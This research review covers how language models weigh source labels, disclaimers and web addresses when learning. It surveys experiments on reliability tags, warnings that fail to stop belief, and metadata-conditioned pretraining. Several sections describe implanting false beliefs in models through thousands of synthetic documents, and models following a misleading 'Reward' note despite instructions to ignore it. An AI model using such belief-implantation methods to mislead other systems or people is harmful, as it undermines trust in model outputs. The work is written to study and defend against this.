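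The researchers have no explanation for this result. The order reversed when they combined the two stages into one, so the result may depend on how training is arranged. The gap between the original two tags still shows that the model treated them differently, but it may come more from the model discounting the unreliable tag than from it giving extra weight to the reliable one.

### Two news sources that disagree

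Each alias in the tag experiment had only one definition. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when two sources conflict. They invented 60 chatbots and gave each one two descriptions, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". The sources disagreed about what each chatbot did, such as whether it answered in German.

For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained descriptions with no named source, each matching the description from one of the two outlets. The researchers varied how often these matched TechNews. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on the text, they asked it what the other 20 chatbots did. The table shows the average of five training runs.

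| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

With only 20 test chatbots, the 60% in the first row could easily be due to chance. In the other rows, the model nearly always sided with the more reliable outlet, even when that outlet had been right only three-quarters of the time.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the much smaller effect measured for the random tags. The two outlets' claims competed directly, so a small difference in the probabilities the model gave them could decide the answer. A model that gave TechNews a 75% probability of being right, and always gave its most likely answer, would match TechNews every time. The results therefore show which source the model favoured but not how strongly.

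The results also don't show whether the model used the source during training or when answering. It may have absorbed TechNews's claims more strongly during training. Or it may have stored both claims with their sources and learned that text without a named source usually repeats TechNews. Both would produce the same answers, but only the second would require the model to remember sources.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether the model could recall a chatbot's description. They also asked it to behave as the more reliable source described, but the early results were inconclusive. In their other experiments, recalling a description was easier than acting on one, especially for small models.

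Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, interpret the tag and news-source results as cases in which models use their training data to infer how reliable a source is. Their own experiments suggest that models make such inferences unevenly. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed it examples of one chatbot's behavior and asked for its name. The model reliably identified only the chatbot that answered in German.

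### A label can matter because of its record, not its meaning

Another experiment separates a label's meaning from its ability to predict the correct answer. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions in which a note reading "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. They then moved the note to a wrong option, and the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without the notes.

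The effect was just as strong when the note used the nonsense word "Florp" in training and testing. It depended on how often the note had been right in training. On one set of test questions, a model followed the misleading note 5% of the time if the note had marked the correct option in half the training questions, and 95% of the time if it had done so in all of them.

Telling the models to ignore the note did not help. Even when Jia and Wu included this instruction throughout training, the models followed the note more than 99% of the time. The note still predicted every correct answer, so training did not reward the models for following the instruction.

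The models could see these notes when they answered, so the experiment did not test how models weight sources during training. But it shows that a model can learn to use a label with no prior meaning, and that a plain instruction can have little effect when following it does not improve the model's predictions. A warning that a document is false may fail for a similar reason.

### Documents that say their own claims are false

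In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about invented claims. The models' rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% before training to 92.4% after training on documents that presented the claims without warning, and to 88.6% after training on documents that said the claims were false.

The warnings therefore prevented only about 4% of the increase in belief. Models also absorbed the claims when Mayne and colleagues labeled them as fiction, attributed them to unreliable sources, or said they were unlikely to be true.

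Adding corrections to the documents worked better, but belief was still 39.9%, far above the starting rate. Putting the negation inside the claim was effective. For the knuckle myth, this would mean writing "cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis" instead of stating the myth and adding that it is false.

Earlier experiments by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had found something similar. In *Believe It or Not*, they tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, usually one at a time. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They measured belief mainly by asking Llama questions and having a model judge whether the answers fitted the false fact or the truth.

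Some of the false facts were "egregious", such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, or false but believable accounts of recent events.

Slocum and colleagues then added disclaimers to the top of every document. One version said that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous disclaimer, which said that the document came from "Makebelievistan", did not change this.

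When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified the disclaimers and recognized that the documents were false. People can come to believe a claim after forgetting a warning about it, but this model could still judge the documents correctly when the warning was in front of it. It had the ability needed to weigh sources at answer time but did not apply it to what it learned in training.

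Popular errors are usually more like the plausible claims than the egregious ones. The belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, for example, doesn't contradict anything as basic as the law of gravity. Disclaimers would therefore be least effective for the kind of claim that people most often get wrong.

### Does a credible source make a false fact more believable?

Slocum and colleagues also changed who appeared to be making the claims. In one set of documents, they replaced invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones. In another, they used believable invented names, and in a third they removed all signs of credibility. These changes did not affect how strongly the model believed the false facts.

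Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests. This broadly agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that models learn more from newspapers and scientific reports than from less formal writing. But the rewriting often also made the documents more generic, so it is hard to tell whether the loss of technical language caused the drop in belief.

It mattered more whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the false fact clearly. This fits the experiments on unlabeled documents, in which consistent errors were much harder for a model to reject than scattered ones. A famous name adds little if thousands of other documents already contain the same claim.

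### Was the label useful for prediction?

The experiments differ most clearly in whether using the label helped the model predict its training text. In the tag experiment, a model that relied on a definition under the unreliable tag would predict the answers wrongly. In the news-source experiment, knowing which outlet was reliable helped the model predict the unsourced descriptions. The model could therefore learn from its prediction errors which label to rely on.

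If every document about an invented claim carries a warning, the model could learn that the claim appears only after warnings, or it could learn the claim in general. Both would predict the training documents equally well. Ordinary web text would not correct the more general lesson, because it doesn't mention a claim that someone has just invented.

This explanation is an inference from comparing the experiments, and there is a good objection to it. Models have already been trained on a great deal of text in which words such as "false" and "hoax" carry their usual meanings, so they should not need a further training stage to learn that a claim labelled false tends to conflict with other text.

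In a small additional test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". When asked directly for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on the "is" definitions. It did no better on them when asked about facts that follow from the names, such as the country where a person lived. So the model's existing knowledge of negation affected what it learned, but the effect did not extend to every use of the information.

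A direct test would add a first training stage for warnings, like the one used for the random tags. In this stage, a model would train on warned and unwarned documents, along with questions whose answers contradicted the warned documents and agreed with the others. It would then train on new warned documents, without questions about them. If it absorbed fewer of their claims than a model that had skipped the first stage, this would support the explanation. If not, the difference would need another explanation.

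### How large is the disagreement?

The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because a label can have a real effect that is too small to stop a model from learning a claim. The reliable tag modestly changed which definitions a model used, and the warnings in *Negation Neglect* slightly lowered belief, from 92.4% to 88.6%.

Measuring belief near its upper limit can make an effect look small. The change from 92.4% to 88.6% is as large in log-odds as a change from 50% to 39%. If models had seen fewer documents about each claim, and documents without warnings had produced a belief rate of 50%, the same warnings might have looked more useful. This assumes that warnings shift log-odds by the same amount at both levels, which may not be true.

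The difference in the amount of training supports this concern. In the second stage of the tag experiment, the model saw each short definition ten times. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, although belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. A label that shifts a model toward one of two isolated claims could easily have no visible effect on a claim repeated in tens of thousands of documents.

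Saturation can't be the whole explanation, however. With the same large training sets, disclaimers still reduced belief in egregious facts, and added corrections reduced belief to 39.9% in *Negation Neglect*. A small effect also wouldn't be enough in practice. A developer who labels a myth as false wants the model to reject it, and a belief rate of 88.6% is a failure even if the rate would have been higher without the label.

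### Why wording the claim differently works

Changing the wording of a claim affects training more directly than adding a warning. If a document says that knuckle cracking "does not cause arthritis", the model has to predict the word "not". If it instead opens with a warning and then repeats the myth in its usual wording, the model has to predict the same words as in a document that endorses the myth.

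A warning makes up a smaller share of the text in a longer document. The documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments were about 500 tokens long and their shorter disclaimer was a single sentence, so almost all the text the model had to predict still supported the false fact. Added corrections may have helped more in *Negation Neglect* because they change more of the text, but this is a conjecture.

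An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu shows the benefit of rewriting false documents before training on them. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires, while 183 had faced some form of legal action. Tian and Rizoiu trained some copies of a model on these posts, others on the same posts with the errors corrected, and others on neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

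| Training text | Answers that said police had arrested people for arson |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Most of the 15 answers were to prompts that never mentioned arson. The number of such answers ranged from 2 of 12 to 8 of 12 across the three training runs, but the corrected posts never produced more than one in a run.

Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. When posts gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests, the model still said that police had arrested people for arson. They did not test posts with warning labels, so the experiment can't show how much better rewriting is than labeling. But together with *Negation Neglect*, it suggests that a correction works best when it replaces the false statement instead of accompanying it.

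### How a tag might change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations for the tag effect, which could both be true. One concerns gradients. A gradient shows how changing each of a model's weights would change its loss on a piece of text, and training adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. If the model takes a small training step on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

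ΔL(question) ≈ −η × (g_definition · g_question)

Here η is the step size, and the dot product is large when the two gradients are large and point in similar directions. The better aligned they are, the more the model's answer improves when it learns the definition. A tag could therefore change how much the model learns from a definition by changing this alignment.

After the first stage, before the model had trained on the new definitions, the researchers measured how closely the gradients for those definitions aligned with the gradients for the related questions. The alignment was closer for definitions under the reliable tag. This is good evidence that the tag had changed how the model would learn, but it does not explain how the alignment arose.

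The suspected cause of the tag effect is training on small batches of examples, which tends to favor weights for which different examples have similar gradients. The effect weakened as the batch size increased, and effectively disappeared when the model trained on nearly all the examples at once. But the model also became worse at every other part of the task, so this cause alone may not explain the change.

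The other explanation is selective retrieval: the model might store definitions differently according to their tags, then learn to retrieve mainly from where it stores the reliable ones. To test a version of this idea, the researchers trained a probe to detect from the model's internal activity which tag an alias had appeared with. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance, which makes it unlikely that the model was retrieving the tag when it answered. But the probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

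The failed probe suggests that a model can give more weight to a reliable source during training without remembering which source supplied each piece of information. The model used definitions from the reliable source more, but the probe could not identify their source from the model's internal activity. This evidence is limited because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

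The gradient account also suggests why warnings often fail. A warning would protect a model only if it stopped a training step on the false claim from making false answers more likely. A model might understand the warning and recognize that the document is false without this preventing that effect. Applying the account to warnings is conjecture, since the researchers measured gradients only for the tags.

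### Training a model to pretend

One intervention in *Believe It or Not* kept the model from believing even plausible false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a list of the false facts, labelled as false, and an instruction to pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed this opening text, the model no longer showed belief in the facts.

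The researchers suggest that the model learned the false claims as part of a role, so its normal answers did not change. An ordinary disclaimer, in their view, gave it no role to play, so the training changed what it treated as true. This fits the persona hypothesis, in which a model learns what different kinds of writers would say. But the researchers did not identify a role-playing mechanism inside the model, and they present their explanation only as likely.

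*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a related but less specific account. It studies training a model with instructions to show an unwanted trait, so that the trait appears less often when the instructions are absent. It proposes that the instructions make the trait more likely from the start, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt the trait in general.

The loss function shows how this could work. If a model gives the next word a probability p, the direct push to raise that word's score is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a model gives the key word of a false statement a probability of 0.1 after a disclaimer and 0.9 after an instruction to pretend. The push would be nine times smaller after the instruction. These figures are invented, but an instruction to pretend should generally make false statements easier to predict than a disclaimer would.

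Listing the false facts in advance can't explain the result by itself, because the longer disclaimer also summarized the false story and did not prevent belief in the plausible facts. The format also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues put the instruction to pretend at the top of documents, it prevented belief in egregious facts and weakened other beliefs on one of the harder tests, but it gave full protection only in conversations. The conversation format was not enough by itself, because ordinary disclaimers in conversations helped only with egregious facts.

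The result suggests that a label might work better against popular errors if it specifies what kind of text to produce, not just whether the text is true. For example, an instruction to write as a worried relative would could be placed before a forum post that repeats a myth. The model might then learn the myth as something worried relatives say. No experiment described here tests this with ordinary web documents, and *Inoculation Prompting* studied only supervised fine-tuning.

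### Fine-tuning is a narrow test of labels

Nearly all these language experiments fine-tuned an existing model on a narrow set of artificial text. Pretraining would give a model more opportunities to learn to use a label. A medical journal's name might appear on articles about thousands of subjects, many of which other documents also discuss. The model could learn how well the journal's claims agree with those documents, much as a fine-tuned model learned which tag agreed with the answers.

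Real sources also have less consistent records than the random tags. A news site may be reliable on elections but poor on health, and a forum may contain both myths and expert corrections. The tag experiment found no preference when the tags were right only half the time, so a model may learn little from a website's name if the site's reliability varies by subject.

*Believe It or Not* provides some evidence against a strong effect from pretraining. The model had presumably read a lot about well-known institutions before fine-tuning, yet their names did not make it learn false facts more readily. But those names appeared in artificial documents, many of which the model rated as highly synthetic when asked, and thousands of documents supported the false facts. A label attached to real documents throughout pretraining gives the model a different kind of evidence to learn from.

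## Pretraining on web text with its addresses attached

Much pretraining text comes from web pages, and developers usually remove each page's address before training. A web address is a form of provenance metadata, or information about where a document came from. In source-conditioned pretraining, developers keep the address, so from the start of training, each claim appears with the site that published it.

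Several experiments have found that models learn faster this way. The evidence that they also repeat fewer popular errors is much weaker.

### From control codes to web addresses

The idea goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 language model by Keskar and colleagues. They put a "control code", such as the name of the source, before each training document. Users could then put a code before a prompt to get that kind of text.

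Later work labeled text by quality instead. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored training text with a reward model, a program trained to predict what people prefer. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, they put a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They then put the "good" marker before prompts. The resulting models matched human preferences much better than models that had ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. Using this method against popular errors would require a scorer that recognizes them, whereas addresses come with the text and require no such judgment.

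Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested web addresses on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, MeCo, works as follows:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org.
2. The model learns to predict the document but not the address.
3. For the last 10%, the model trains on plain text, so that it also works without addresses.

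In the first stage, the loss on a document with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on is

L = −Σ log P(xᵢ | address, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The address can influence every prediction, but the model isn't trained to predict the address. Given the address, the model can learn directly what each source tends to publish, whereas a model trained on plain text has to infer what kind of source the text came from.

The last stage matters because people usually ask questions without giving an address. When Gao and colleagues left it out, the model averaged 50.3 on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for a standard model. With it, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text, averaged 56.7. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

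### Did the addresses make models more truthful?

One of the ten tests was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, with five worked examples in each prompt. The standard 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 35.2 and the MeCo model 38.5, a gain equivalent to about 27 of the 817 questions.

Two changes that gave the model no information about sources helped almost as much. Training on documents selected by a quality classifier raised the score to 37.8, and so did training on 50% more text. MeCo's lead over each amounts to about six questions.

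Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, they repeated the last tenth of the standard model's training with different text, and the TruthfulQA scores ranged from 34.7 to 35.5. Entirely separate runs could differ more. For example, changing how the standard model handled neighboring documents moved its score from 35.2 to 36.7.

The results for other models better indicate how reliable the gain is. DCLM, RefinedWeb and C4 are collections of web text.

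| Parameters | Training text | Standard model | MeCo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 32.0 | 39.5 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 35.2 | 35.0 |

Addresses improved TruthfulQA scores at 1.6 billion parameters on all three collections, but not at any other size. Across the four sizes trained on DCLM, the average TruthfulQA score was nearly identical with and without addresses. The average over all ten tests rose with addresses at every size, so their general benefit is better supported than any effect on truthfulness.

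Li, Cai and Shen (2026) retested the released 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model in *KoCo*. It scored 36.3 on TruthfulQA instead of the original 38.5, although its scores on six other tests were within 0.4 points of the originals. A difference in how the two teams ran TruthfulQA may therefore account for much of the apparent gain.

TruthfulQA scores can also rise when a model gets worse. The MeCo model that never trained on plain text scored 41.0, higher than the finished one, although its score on a common-sense test had fallen from 64.8 to 37.2. The standard model's TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 after 16 billion tokens to 35.2 after 160 billion, while its average over the ten tests rose. This fits Lin and colleagues' prediction that imitative falsehoods become more common as models fit their training text better. A small gain on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't show that a model has learned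 to prefer reliable sources.

### Grouping documents or judging sources?

Gao and colleagues also tried other labels. In one version, they replaced each site's address with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" for Wikipedia. Documents from the same site still shared a label, but the label didn't identify the site.

| Label before each document | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
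| None | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Site address, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 | 38.5 |
| Random string for each site | 56.7 | 37.9 |
| Topic written by another model | 56.6 | 38.6 |
| Ending of the address only, such as "org" | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| Full page address | 56.8 | 35.6 |

The random strings worked as well as real addresses on average. The model therefore didn't need to recognize site names, and grouping documents seems to have been enough.

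This does not rule out learning which sites are reliable. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, random tags came to influence what a model learned because they predicted whether a definition agreed with other text. If a random string marked thousands of Wikipedia articles, a model could likewise learn how often text with that string agrees with other text. But grouping documents by site can also help prediction for reasons unrelated to reliability. Documents from one site often share a subject and a style, and a tag identifying a particular forum would help a model predict the forum's myths as well as its correct claims.

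Two other results make it unlikely that reliability explains the whole effect. Labels describing a document's topic worked about as well as labels identifying its site. The most common 2% of addresses covered 65% of the documents, but when the researchers kept only those addresses and marked the rest "unknown", the average fell from 56.7 to 56.3. Sites with few documents apparently contributed to the gain, even though they give a model little evidence of their reliability.

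The TruthfulQA scores don't rise steadily with the amount of source information either. Full page addresses include the site's name but scored barely better than no label, while "org" or "com" alone scored nearly as well as the site address. Each label had one run, so these differences may be mostly noise.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the model might learn to prioritize useful sources, or that it might better organize what it learns without judging quality. They did not test which explanation was right.

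### Protecting useful facts from junk

The best evidence that a model can prioritize a marked source comes from artificial text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. With 100 exposures to each fact and no other text, the models stored up to about one bit of information per parameter.

They then mixed these useful biographies with junk, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. The junk biographies described 100 million other people, so a model rarely saw the same person twice. With the same 100 exposures, the model's capacity for useful facts could fall twentyfold. When the researchers put a special token before every useful biography, that capacity fell only twofold. With 300 exposures and the token, the loss disappeared.

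The model could learn that the token marked useful text without being told, because facts that followed the token came up again, while junk facts usually did not. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that site addresses would similarly let a model find and prioritize sites rich in knowledge.

But this kind of junk is very different from a popular myth. It used up the model's capacity without contradicting anything useful. When the junk instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did not impair the model's learning of the useful facts, even without the token. A popular myth is also repeated often, so it should take up little capacity, but it competes with the correct answer to the same question.

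The token might even lead the model to favor the wrong sites if it works by marking facts that recur. The claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis recurs on many forums, while a correction may appear in only a few journals. Allen-Zhu and Li's result shows that a source label can help a model prioritize what it memorizes, but not that the model would memorize the correct claim when sources disagree.

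### Naming a site in the prompt

Putting an address before a question can also help the model answer it. Gao and colleagues tested the 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model this way, without worked examples. The addresses included factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 4chan.org, a message board known for offensive posts.

| Test | No address | 4chan.org | factmonster.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 69.6 | 66.7 | 70.7 |
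| Harder science questions | 43.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| Common sense | 54.7 | 53.6 | 60.9 |
| Elementary science facts | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.4 |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so the address changed only how it used what it had learned, as the mixture formula predicts.

For TruthfulQA, the researchers invented an address, factcheckfun.com. Using it raised the MeCo model's score from 38.5 to 40.1 and the standard model's from 35.2 to 37.1. The standard model gained slightly more, so training with addresses did not make the model respond more strongly to this one. When Li, Cai and Shen tried the MeCo paper's addresses on the same model, its TruthfulQA score fell slightly, from 36.3 to 36.1.

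Nobody had published anything at the invented address, so the model had no record to judge it by. Any effect must have come from the words in the name, which suggest a site that checks facts. A new random string would not have this effect because it suggests nothing about the site. So although real names don't seem necessary for faster learning, they let users choose a kind of source by describing it.

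### Which labels speed up training?

Other researchers have had mixed results with MeCo. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They put full page addresses, quality scores, or broad topic and format labels before 90% of the documents. They added nothing to the other 10%, which they mixed in throughout training.

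Only the addresses sped up training. With addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Adding quality scores to the addresses removed the benefit. The researchers could not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different training text, models and testing software. They did not report TruthfulQA scores.

Quality scores didn't help, even though they are a more direct guide than an address to which documents the model should trust. The scores measured educational value, not truth, and the training text had already excluded low-scoring documents. Only three levels remained, so each score gave the model little information.

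*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with finer scores, which ran from 25 to 50. These sped up training about as much as addresses did. Detailed topic labels also helped, though less. Combining the finer scores with addresses gave no lasting extra benefit.

They also tested the parts of the address separately. The average score on nine tests was 46.7 with standard training, 47.7 with full addresses, 47.2 with only the site's name, and 46.9 with only the rest of the address, which often describes the page's subject. Both parts therefore seem to help, though only the site's name identifies the source.

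Some of the benefit doesn't require any information about the document. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues put the same five blank tokens before every text, the average rose to 47.1. The model learned to attend to these tokens differently depending on the text's quality, so it apparently inferred quality from the text itself.

Labels placed after the document, where the model had to predict them, could also help. Detailed topics worked best in this position, while addresses gave almost no gain. Methods that teach models to cite their training documents can similarly place an identifier after each text.

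In probing experiments, models trained with addresses encoded a text's authorship and educational quality better than a standard model did. The persona hypothesis requires models to recognize reliable writers, which takes some ability of this kind. But well-written educational text can still contain a myth, and the experiments did not test whether the models used their estimates of quality to choose between conflicting claims.

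Developers have begun to use these labels in much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters whose developers began each training document with labels for its content type, language, subject area and source. The model first learned to predict both the labels and the documents, and later only the documents.

### Why short questions may be a problem

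In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that labels can harm a model that later has to work without them. They used artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that generate strings of symbols. Each string followed one of 32 combinations of rules, and five labels together identified the combination. The researchers showed some or all of these labels with half the training strings and hid them for the rest.

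They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabeled string. The table shows how often it completed the string grammatically.

| Symbols shown | Trained with no labels | With one label | With three labels | With all five labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 80% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 86% | 82% |

To complete an unlabeled string, a model has to infer which rules apply and then follow them. Labels make it easier to learn to follow the rules, but a model that often sees labels gets less practice at inferring them. After five symbols, the internal activity of models trained with three or five labels revealed almost nothing about which rules applied. These models caught up with the others after more symbols.

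The results of Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi fit this pattern. With five worked examples in the prompt, their models trained with addresses averaged 47.8, compared with 46.7 for standard training. Without examples, the averages were 46.9 and 46.7.

A model trained with addresses might know exactly what forums and journals say about knuckle cracking, yet be poor at telling which of them a short, bare question about it suggests. That would not necessarily make the model less truthful, because a model that recognizes when a question sounds like a forum post is more likely to repeat the myth. Higuchi and colleagues measured whether models followed the right grammar, but for popular errors the most likely source is often the wrong one to follow.

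The five worked examples in Gao and colleagues' TruthfulQA prompts may matter for a different reason. They presumably showed correct answers, which would suggest a careful writer. If training with addresses makes a model better at continuing a prompt as its apparent writer would, it might improve answers that follow such examples but not answers to bare questions. None of these experiments compared TruthfulQA results with and without the examples.

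### Choosing between competing answers

To resist a myth, a model that has learned more than one answer to a question needs to choose the right one. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested a similar choice using questions whose answers depend on the country. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia.

Researchers trained models on news articles, either with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then asked each of 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country and continent in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model's preference switched to the right answer for each place.

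| Parameters | Trained without source labels | Trained with source labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The comparison is well controlled because the articles, the amount of training and the prompts were the same. Source labels helped at both sizes, but the larger model still switched 21.4% of the time when trained without them. It must have learned from the articles themselves which facts belonged to which country.

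In a separate test of how well the models predicted news text, the address alone gave most of the benefit of the full set of labels. But labels could not make up for missing articles. When the researchers left a continent's articles out of the training text, predictions for its news got worse whether or not the model had labels. Likewise, an address can't help a model correct a myth if no site in the training text gives the right answer.

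Each answer in this test is true somewhere, and the prompt indicates which one to give. A question about a popular error usually has no such cue, so the model would have to favor the reliable source without being prompted to.

### The closest test of popular errors

Li, Cai and Shen come closest to testing this directly. They continued training the MeCo model on 8 billion tokens, with three labels before each document: the type of source, the type of content and how long the information would stay valid. Another language model chose the labels from the page's address and text. It might label a document as academic reference material that never goes out of date, or as a short-lived opinion from a personal account.

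| Model and prompt | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| MeCo model before further training | 36.3 |
| Further training on plain text | 35.2 |
| Further training with labels | 36.6 |
| The same labeled model, with a reliable source named in the prompt | 40.4 |
| The same labeled model, with opinion from a personal x.com account named in the prompt | 34.8 |

Without a source in the prompt, the labeled model scored only 1.4 points higher than the one whose training continued on plain text. Naming a reliable source added another 3.8 points, and naming an unreliable one lowered the score. As expected of a model trained to predict text, the labeled model had apparently learned that different kinds of sources give different answers, but it did not default to the reliable kind.

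Post-training might supply that default, but Gao and colleagues did not study how it interacts with their method. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which tests media literacy in language models, also suggests further work on conditional pretraining. It notes that models rarely see several documents on one subject together during training, so they get little practice comparing sources.

No published pretraining run appears to have directly measured whether source labels make a model less likely to repeat misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores are only a partial substitute, because none of these experiments checked how often the false answers appeared in the training text or which sites they came from.

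A direct test would use training data in which a known number of documents repeat each myth and a smaller number, from more reliable sites, correct it. Researchers could train one model with the real addresses, another with the same addresses shuffled among the documents, and a third with none. They would then ask each model about the myths, with and without a reliable site in the prompt. If the model trained with real addresses repeated fewer myths than the one trained with shuffled addresses, the information about sources would explain the difference. If it did so only when the prompt named a reliable site, the model would have learned what reliable sources say without learning to prefer them.

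## Whether models can say where they learned something

A model trained on web pages with their addresses might learn what forums and journals tend to publish, yet lack the source memory to say which of them taught it that knuckle cracking causes arthritis. For adults, source memory matters most when they find a reason to doubt a source after accepting its claims. A model would be in a similar position if its developer discovered, after training, that a website had been publishing false medical advice.

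Ordinary pretraining does little to teach models to say where they learned something, because predicting the next word of one document rarely depends on knowing where an earlier document came from. Researchers have therefore tried to train this ability directly.

### Tying facts to document identifiers

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, took an existing model, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and taught it to cite its training documents:

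1. They trained it on 100,000 short artificial documents, each containing facts about a few invented people. Every document had its own identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from parts of the people's surnames.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the documents and to give the right identifier after each answer.
3. They asked it about the other half, allowing it to output only identifiers that existed.

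Putting the identifier only once, at the start or end of a document, worked poorly, perhaps because the model linked it to the document as a whole instead of to each fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. With random eight-digit identifiers, the figure was still 39.8%, so the surnames can't explain most of the result.

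Repeating the identifiers added about 80% more training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Another version added fewer tokens by putting the identifier once, at the end of the document, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This version also produced reasonable citations and harmed text prediction less, but its answers were longer.

Both versions needed data augmentation, in this case training on several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying single facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations, perhaps because each copy had a different identifier. Each fact in the main experiment had only one source, but a popular myth has thousands, so there may be no single document for a model to remember.

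### Citing real documents

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the same idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, using each document's title as its identifier. Repeating the title after each fact, as Khalifa and colleagues had done, barely helped on most of this material. The models had mainly learned to link titles to exact wording, but real questions often paraphrase a document or combine several parts of it.

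To address this, Huang and colleagues added generated exercises. Some named a document and asked what it contained, while others asked a question and gave an answer with the supporting titles. The table compares this method with simply placing the title at the end of each passage, for a model with 7 billion parameters. Scores are out of 100.

| Material | Answer score, title only | Answer score, with exercises | Citation precision, title only | Citation precision, with exercises |
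|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 21.5 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 14.5 | 17.6 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 65.7 | 66.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 24.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The exercises contained about seven times as many tokens as the original text. In a smaller test, citations were still improving when the researchers raised the ratio to 16. The model also did more than guess plausible titles. In a test using only the invented documents, about 40% of its citations were right even when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the correct title did.

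GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that had no such training, scored 93.0 for its answers about scientific papers and zero for its citations. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers could not restrict GPT-4.1 to real titles. But the result shows that a model can learn a great deal from documents it can't name.

The improvement in answers is weak evidence that source memory makes models more truthful. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models' exposure to the facts in more forms. Their tests also mostly measure whether answers agree with the documents, and some of the documents are invented, so answers about those count as correct when they match made-up claims.

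### Naming a training set

A developer tracing a bad answer may only need to know which dataset it came from. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets a tag. They then trained two models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to add the right tag to an answer whenever the prompt began with a special token. The models named the correct dataset about 96% of the time on new questions.

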